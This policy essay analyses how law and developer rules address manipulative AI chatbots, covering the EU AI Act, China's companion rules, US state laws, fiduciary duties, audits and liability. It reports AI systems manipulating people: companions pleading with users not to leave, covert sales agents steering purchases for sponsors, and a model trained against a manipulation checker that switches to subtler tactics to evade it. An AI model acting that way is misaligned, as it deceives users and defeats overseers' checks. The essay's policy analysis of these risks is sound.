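The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. It names four risks that signatories must always assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. Signatories must test for the risk, use criteria they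 set in advance to decide whether it is acceptable, add safeguards where needed, and report to the EU's AI Office.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation in Europe, months after it removed persuasion from its own framework. But signatories still choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could get the same test result and reach different decisions.

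*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* notes that the Code defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Counting manipulative techniques in transcripts would therefore not be enough to assess the risk the Code describes.

### What each limit can reach

Suppose a tenants' group and a property company both ask a chatbot to help them argue about a proposed rent cap. A rule against helping with political campaigns would deny help to both, but the company could hire a writer, while the tenants might have nobody else to ask. A narrower rule against manipulation would let the tenants get help, but it would catch only requests that look manipulative. In the Gemini experiments on public policy, giving the model a goal without mentioning manipulation worked about as well as listing manipulative techniques.

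Restrictions can also make a model less useful. Participants who discussed health with Gemini found it less knowledgeable, less helpful and more repetitive than those who discussed finance or policy. When Gemini had only a covert goal, its average helpfulness score was 2.7 out of 5 in health and 4.3 in policy. The researchers suspect that its built-in safeguards on health made it stick too closely to the information in its instructions. They didn't test Gemini without those safeguards, so the subject itself may explain the difference.

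Training a model against manipulation goes further than training it to refuse requests, because it also affects conversations in which nobody asked for manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using language models to classify manipulative text and using human feedback in training. But a model trained to satisfy an unreliable checker may learn only to avoid what the checker detects. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues removed harmful conversations from their training data, the model switched to subtler tactics. Training against manipulation could also discourage honest warnings that frighten people, such as a doctor's warning to a smoker about lung cancer. Google DeepMind's definition of an appeal to fear covers only exaggerated or invented dangers, but judging whether a danger is exaggerated requires knowing the facts.

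A requirement to be truthful restricts honest persuaders less than dishonest ones. In the conspiracy experiments described earlier, it more than halved a chatbot's power to promote false theories but did little to reduce its power to debunk them. It offers much less protection when each side has plenty of true facts to choose from. Gemini, when given only a covert goal, was also told not to deceive anyone, and it still changed more minds about policy than the cards did, though the study doesn't report how accurate its claims were. A strict rule could also stop a model from making reasonable predictions that nobody can yet verify, such as how a rent cap would affect the supply of flats.

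Monitoring accounts can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows, such as one customer generating posts for forty different personas. It can also flag many innocent people. Suppose a checker catches 94% of manipulative messages, as Google DeepMind's did on clear examples, and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If one message in 200 is manipulative, 10,000 messages contain 50 manipulative ones. The checker flags 47 of those and about 100 harmless ones, so roughly two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Somebody then has to read the flagged messages, which are private, or the company will suspend customers who did nothing wrong. A charity that writes thousands of appeals would be at particular risk of wrongful suspension.

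Outside testing blocks no messages, so it barely affects legitimate persuaders, apart from a possible delay in getting new models. It also provides a check on developers, who have a commercial reason to find their own products safe. OpenAI promises outside evaluation of capabilities only for the risks it tracks, which no longer include persuasion, and only when it considers deeper testing necessary and can arrange it. Signatories to the Code of Practice are expected to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. Persuasion is also hard to test frequently, because the best evidence comes from large experiments with people, whereas OpenAI wants automated tests that can keep up with its releases. Google DeepMind has published its test materials, which should make it easier for others to run the same experiments.

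Almost all of these limits depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Google DeepMind warns that releasing a model's weights may let others remove any safeguards trained into it. Someone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing requests, reward it for persuading people, and delete any instruction to be truthful. The developer also can't monitor what the model writes on someone else's computer. Outside testing is the exception, since anyone can test a downloadable model, but nobody can recall the copies if the results are bad.

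Downloadable models can also weaken the safeguards on other models. Google DeepMind may consider, when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, that similar models with fewer safeguards are already available, because releasing one more would then add little risk. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards for the risks it tracks if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, say publicly what it is changing, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. This reasoning is sound for a propagandist who can switch to the model with fewer safeguards. It is much less convincing for the millions of people who use a company's chatbot every day, because a manipulative model somewhere else does them no harm unless they talk to it.

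## What the law forbids and requires

A developer can withdraw a limit it has set for itself, but it risks a penalty if it breaks the law. The European Union bans some manipulative AI systems and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. China regulates chatbots that imitate human companions, and several American states have laws on AI companions or AI in election campaigns.

### The European ban, condition by condition

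Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans several uses of AI, including manipulative and deceptive techniques (Article 5(1)(a)) and the exploitation of vulnerable people (Article 5(1)(b)). Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the European Commission published its interpretation of them in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means.

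To apply Article 5(1)(a), a regulator must establish four things:

1. Somebody put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques materially distorted people's behaviour, or aimed to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. As a result, they decided something they would not otherwise have decided.
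4. This caused significant harm to them or to others, or was reasonably likely to.

A subliminal technique might be an image that flashes past too quickly to notice. Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or emotional weak points, and deceptive ones present false or misleading information. Under the guidelines, a technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody meant to manipulate. A model may have learned it from its training text, or because people's feedback rewarded it, as happened with the simulated therapist described earlier. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation, provided the developer took suitable precautions. They are similarly lenient about false statements a model makes by mistake, if the provider has warned users and the system is not meant for sensitive subjects such as health or elections.

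The distortion must be more than a minor influence. The Commission considers a decision informed only if the person knows the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Regulators do not have to prove that anyone has changed their behaviour. They borrow a test from consumer law and ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average person in the group it targets. This test would fail for a chatbot that manipulates only the most susceptible 2% of its users, because the average user notices nothing wrong. The guidelines therefore let regulators look at specific individuals when the manipulation is highly personalised.

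Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators consider how severe and lasting it is, how vulnerable the victims are and how many people it affects. But the effect on each individual must be significant. A chatbot that tricks a million people into overpaying by €5 each probably falls outside the ban, even though the total loss is €5 million.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. In these cases, a regulator has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make informed decisions. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability because anyone can be lonely, so a lonely adult has to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

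A company that breaks either ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission cites these fines, and the interference with other people's freedoms, as reasons to read the bans narrowly.

### A companion, a campaigner and a salesman

No court has yet settled how the ban applies to persuasive chatbots. Going by the guidelines, three invented examples would probably come out like this:

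| | Flattering companion | Truthful but one-sided campaign bot | Covert sales agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes, if it exploits emotional dependence | Doubtful | Probably, because it hides whom it works for |
| Distorted behaviour through an impaired decision | Possible among dependent users | Hard to show | Probable if the steering is strong |
| Significant harm | Only in serious cases | Hard to show | Only if buyers lose a lot |
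| Probable outcome | Banned in serious cases | Lawful under Article 5 | Usually lawful under Article 5 |

Under the guidelines, the ban covers some companion apps but not others. One of their examples of psychological harm is an app that imitates human emotions, makes users dependent on it and may lead to suicidal behaviour. Another app uses similar human-like design to be more appealing and keep users engaged, but the ban does not cover it because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

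The AI companions in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues that begged people not to leave are somewhere in between. Keeping someone in a chat for another minute and a half is not a significant harm. But under the guidelines, short-lived effects are more serious when they happen often, so a regulator could try to build a case from months of such delays. It would need evidence of how the delays affected people over that time, which is much harder to collect than transcripts. If the user is 15, the regulator can use Article 5(1)(b), and the guidelines recommend particular caution where children may suffer significant harm.

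A campaign bot that tells only the truth is much less likely to break the law, because supporting a tram line after hearing twenty true facts in its favour is not a physical, psychological or financial injury. The guidelines mention harm to society mainly as something that can compound these other kinds. They do cite a Court of Justice ruling that even accurate information can mislead, depending on how a trader presents it. They also describe lawful persuasion as open about the system's objectives, and a bot that hides its allegiance does not meet that description. A good reason to keep one-sided but truthful speech legal is that a ban on it would also cover most election leaflets.

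Another EU law, the Political Advertising Regulation, would restrict this bot more if its messages count as political advertising. The campaign would have to label them as political advertising and explain how it chose whom to target, including any use of AI. It could target people online only with data they had provided themselves and explicitly agreed to let it use for this purpose, and it could not use especially sensitive data to profile them. The required notices tell a voter more than an AI label does and are closer to the disclosure of a chatbot's aim that roughly halved its effect in the British experiment, although they need not include the bot's instructions.

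The covert sales agent resembles the bookshop's chatbot, whose customers stood to lose only the price of a book. The guidelines' example of significant financial harm, by contrast, is a chatbot that sells fraudulent products. EU consumer law fits the sales agent better because it prohibits misleading and aggressive selling without requiring significant harm. A shop that hides the fact that its recommendations are paid for may therefore break the law even where Article 5 doesn't apply.

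### The duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the Act covers many more chatbots but requires less of them. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it to tell them they are dealing with an AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, this notice must come no later than the first interaction, and the rule covers AI companions but not recommender systems. The article also requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and visible labels on deepfakes. Published AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a label too, unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

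According to DLA Piper (2026), under the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, calling a chatbot an "assistant", displaying a general banner that the website uses AI, or including a sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough to inform users that they are dealing with an AI. Providers may omit the notice where this is obvious, but the Commission interprets the exception narrowly.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). An amending law published nine days earlier, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed other parts of the Act but not the chatbot notice. Systems already on the market have until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. From that date, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate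 images of people without their consent, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL notes.

According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines on Article 50 become applicable only when the Commission formally adopts them in every official language. On 5 November, its website offered them in 23 of the 24 languages, with Romanian missing. Companies have to obey Article 50 in the meantime.

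Experiments described earlier found that telling people they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from its arguments. Knowing whom it acts for might help more. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* reports that, under the guidelines, AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act. Rosenberg similarly proposes that AI salespeople in augmented reality should look different from real people, announce when they are promoting something, and name the sponsor. The covert sales agent would then have to disclose that the publisher of a novel it recommends has paid for the recommendation.

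### Enforcement, and what the Act leaves to others

The bans on manipulation are almost two years old, but the Commission and national authorities gained their powers to enforce the Act only in August 2026. No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(a) or (b) since then. Anyone affected can complain to a national authority, so cases may follow.

So far, regulators have relied more on older laws. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, €5 million for violations that included processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. The authority did not have to prove that Replika manipulated anyone.

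The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to fill some gaps in EU consumer law, including those on misleading interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalised selling. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, which can take years. Ideas for the act include restricting adverts on AI products that people use for emotional support, and giving providers a duty of care in emotionally sensitive settings.

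Independent testers could also rate AI companions, as Euro NCAP rates the safety of cars. This looks feasible, since the audit of farewells needed only simulated users and found large differences between apps. Published ratings would let parents and customers compare apps, even where no single reply was bad enough to be illegal. Companies would learn to do well on the test, so the testers would have to keep changing it.

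The AI Act also constrains governments less than companies. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, and fines for EU institutions are capped at €1.5 million. A ministry that ran a harmful manipulative chatbot for ordinary domestic purposes would break the law but might not be fined. People who worry most about state propaganda will find this a serious weakness, because a government has unusually good access to its citizens and a strong incentive to classify its own persuasion as public information.

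### China's rules on human-like chatbots

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover AI services that imitate a human personality and offer emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published a draft in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing a service to replace people's social lives, control them psychologically or make them addicted. It required providers to look for signs of emotional dependence and intervene, to remind anyone who had used the service for two hours without a break to pause, and to let users leave when they asked.

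The draft also prohibited emotional manipulation and the use of misleading information or emotional pressure to lead people into unreasonable decisions. It required services to provide a special mode for minors, with time limits and regular reminders of reality, and to get a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship. If anyone explicitly raised suicide, a member of staff had to take over the conversation.

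A rule about letting people leave directly addresses the clingy farewells. It is easier to enforce than the European ban because an inspector can say goodbye to a companion a hundred times and count the replies that try to stop the inspector from leaving, without having to prove that anybody suffered significant harm. Rules against dependence are harder to apply, since a person who talks to a companion every evening may be dependent or may simply enjoy it.

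To detect dependence, a provider also has to monitor its users' emotions. This is a privacy problem, and the company could use a list of its most dependent users to exploit them. A safer version of the rule would keep those assessments away from the people and systems that handle sales and engagement.

In July 2026, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the rules approached. Large companies may have found these agents too hard to make compliant, or not profitable enough. Withdrawal protects future users but does some harm to current ones. Some users grieved when Replika removed one feature, and losing the whole companion could be worse.

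The Chinese rules restrict persuasion by companies but not by the state. The draft required providers to use training data that conformed to "core socialist values". A provider could therefore be forbidden to let its chatbot manipulate a user into buying a gift, while being required to make it reflect the government's view of politics.

### American laws and the First Amendment

The United States has no equivalent of Article 5. Its rules come from individual states and from federal agencies applying older laws. The table shows some of the main measures.

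| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1001 | Bans bots that deceive people about being bots in order to sell something or influence a vote | In force since July 2019 |
| Federal Communications Commission ruling | Applies the rules on artificial voices in automated phone calls to AI voices, so callers generally need consent | Issued February 2024 |
| New York's companion law | Requires companions to have a procedure for suicidal users and to state regularly that they are not human | In force since November 2025 |
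| California's SB 243 | Requires safety procedures for companions, with extra protection for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| California's AB 2839 | Restricted deceptive AI-made election content | Struck down in August 2025 |
| GUARD Act | Would ban AI companions for minors throughout the country | Introduced in Congress in October 2025, not yet law |

SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. The operator must also have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break,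 and it must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit material. From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is more. The $1,000 minimum helps people whose harm is hard to price. But the law does not stop a companion chatbot from flattering an adult or pleading with her to stay. An earlier version would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed this part. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on companion chatbots for children, because he thought it might unintentionally keep minors from using them at all.

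Political messages are even harder to regulate because the First Amendment strongly protects political speech, including much false speech. For example, California's AB 2839 restricted knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content around elections. The maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris and others sued, and a federal judge ruled that the law violated the First Amendment because the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections, such as answering false speech with more speech. That remedy works less well against private chatbot conversations, because opponents can't see them to respond.

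Around 30 US states have laws on deepfakes in campaign adverts, though not all of them require disclaimers, according to Connecticut Public. These laws deal with fabricated pictures and recordings, so they don't affect a chatbot that argues in writing without impersonating anyone.

SB 1001 would cover a campaign bot that poses as a neighbour to win votes by misleading people about what it is telling them. A bot that says it is a bot does not violate the law, even if it conceals every fact that favours the other side. Phone calls are easier to police. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million over calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. The agency fined him for disguising where the calls came from, so it did not have to judge the message's effect on voters.

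In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The order also called for Congress to override state AI rules, but it exempted those on child safety, so the protections for minors in laws such as SB 243 are less at risk than rules about adults.

### A duty of loyalty for AI advisers

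None of these laws requires an AI adviser to put the user's interests first. Burtell and Woodside examined prohibition, identification of AI agents, truthful AI and legal remedies, and concluded that each would leave gaps. Other proposals try to address the relationship between the user and the provider.

The best-known proposal comes from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argued in 2016 that some online companies should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries. They must act in a client's interest because the client has to trust them with sensitive information and can't easily check their work. Balkin argued that these companies have a similar relationship with their users. The idea suits an AI adviser even better than a social network, because people tell an adviser about their debts and marriages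 and then ask it what to do.

Suppose the tenant described earlier asks her assistant whether to accept a rent increase, and a letting agency has paid the assistant's provider to discourage disputes. A duty of loyalty would bar the provider from taking that money and quietly leaving the tribunal off her list. The bookshop's chatbot is a harder case because customers expect a shop to promote its stock. The shop might owe them no loyalty unless it presented the chatbot as an impartial adviser.

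Balkin designed the proposal partly to answer the free-speech objection. American law already restricts what lawyers may say to clients, or do with their secrets, in ways it could never restrict what a stranger says in public. A duty of loyalty would rest on the same kind of relationship and would not restrict public debate. It would also not protect people from strangers, so a rival campaign would owe a voter no such duty, whatever its chatbot knew about her.

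In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. If the company earns its money from advertising, holding users' attention serves the shareholders and may harm the users. A vague duty to users might then change little and make the company look more trustworthy than it is. They have a point, and the duty would probably need specific rules to be effective, such as a ban on undisclosed payments for recommendations. A regulator could test compliance by asking the assistant for a flight with and without the sponsor's instruction. If the assistant recommends a ticket at twice the price only when the instruction is on, the regulator can see the sponsor's influence without knowing what any customer was thinking.

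Rules of this kind don't settle what loyalty means when a person's wishes change. If the woman who told her assistant to refuse her fast food later ordered a burger, the assistant would be loyal whether it refused or placed the order. Human advisers face the same difficulty. Courts mostly punish them for self-dealing and carelessness, and don't require them to find the client's one true interest.

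### Banning influence that adjusts itself to one person

A more direct proposal is to ban systems from measuring their influence on a person and adjusting in real time to increase it, a process Rosenberg compares to a thermostat.

Banning chatbots from adapting to the listener would make them useless, because every decent conversation adapts. A maths tutor who notices a confused reply and tries another explanation is measuring a reaction and adjusting to it, and so is a doctor who finds gentler words for a frightened patient. If the ban covered only "manipulative" adapting, it would bring back all the problems of proof in Article 5.

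A narrower rule could restrict what the software optimises for. A shop might be allowed to have its chatbot answer a customer's objections, but not to have it draft twelve replies, predict how likely each is to make her buy, and send the one most likely to succeed. This rule would be easier to check, since such a scoring model leaves traces in code and training records. It would also restrict speech less, because the shop could still write any of the twelve replies itself.

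The benefit might be small, at least for political persuasion, because choosing replies this way did little to make developers' finished models more persuasive in the *Science* experiments. A company could also train the model on past sales and then switch off the live scoring, so that the model had already learned what works on people like this customer and measured nothing during her conversation. A rule covering only live optimisation would miss this, while one covering all training on sales or engagement would affect a large part of the industry. The trust game experiments suggest that the danger could grow if systems learn to plan over many messages, so lawmakers might reasonably restrict that before it becomes common. They should acknowledge, though, that the evidence is weak.

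### Letting auditors see private conversations

Manipulation in a private chat leaves no public record. A journalist can photograph a misleading advert, but two users of the same chatbot may see entirely different replies. Researchers and regulators therefore want access to real conversations. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but many chatbot conversations take place elsewhere.

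People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families. A central archive of these conversations would attract hackers and governments, and people who knew about it might not ask for help. In its guidelines on Article 5, the Commission also warns that checks for misuse should not become general monitoring.

Auditors might not need many conversations. If a chatbot manipulates 2% of its users, a random sample of 100 users has an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Asking for volunteers would protect privacy better, but the people most attached to their companion chatbot may be the least willing to share its messages, so the sample could miss the users auditors most need to include.

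Testing with simulated users avoids the privacy problem. It worked well for counting clingy farewells because the testers knew what to look for, but it works less well when a model treats people differently based on clues the testers haven't thought of. Alternatively, an outside auditor could run a classifier, like the one Sharma and colleagues used, on the company's own computers and take away only the totals. The auditor would still need permission to read a few flagged conversations, with names removed, because the classifier makes mistakes. A court or an independent body could grant that permission case by case, which would also make it harder for a government to use audits to read its critics' chats.

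### Suing over a chatbot's influence

Liability lets an injured person claim compensation, which gives companies a reason to prevent harm without requiring lawmakers to list every bad technique in advance. But the claimant normally has to show that the chatbot caused her loss, and nobody can observe what she would have done without it.

Experiments on groups can help show whether a chatbot caused an individual's choice. In the bookshop experiment, 61.2% of the customers the chatbot actively steered took a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those using the search page. If the chatbot put off nobody who would have taken one anyway, it caused 38.8 of every 61.2 sponsored choices, or about 63%. A civil court that asks what is more likely than not could therefore find that the chatbot caused an individual buyer's choice.

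The same calculation would defeat many other claims. In the Gemini experiments on public policy, 15% of people donated money after talking with the manipulative version, compared with 12% after reading cards. Even if that difference was real, the chatbot caused only about one in five of the donations made after talking with it. Any single donor would probably lose in court, although the company had collected a good deal of extra money overall. Regulators are better placed because they can act on the average effect, and group lawsuits can do something similar in countries that allow them.

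Lawsuits have so far concerned much graver harm. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.ai, after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its companion chatbots, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue and declined at that stage to treat the output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not establish whether a company can be liable for what its chatbot writes.

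In the EU, a new product liability directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. A claimant won't have to prove that the company was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proving this excessively difficult, a court can presume part of the case in the claimant's favour. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not a changed vote or a purely financial loss, such as an overpriced flight.
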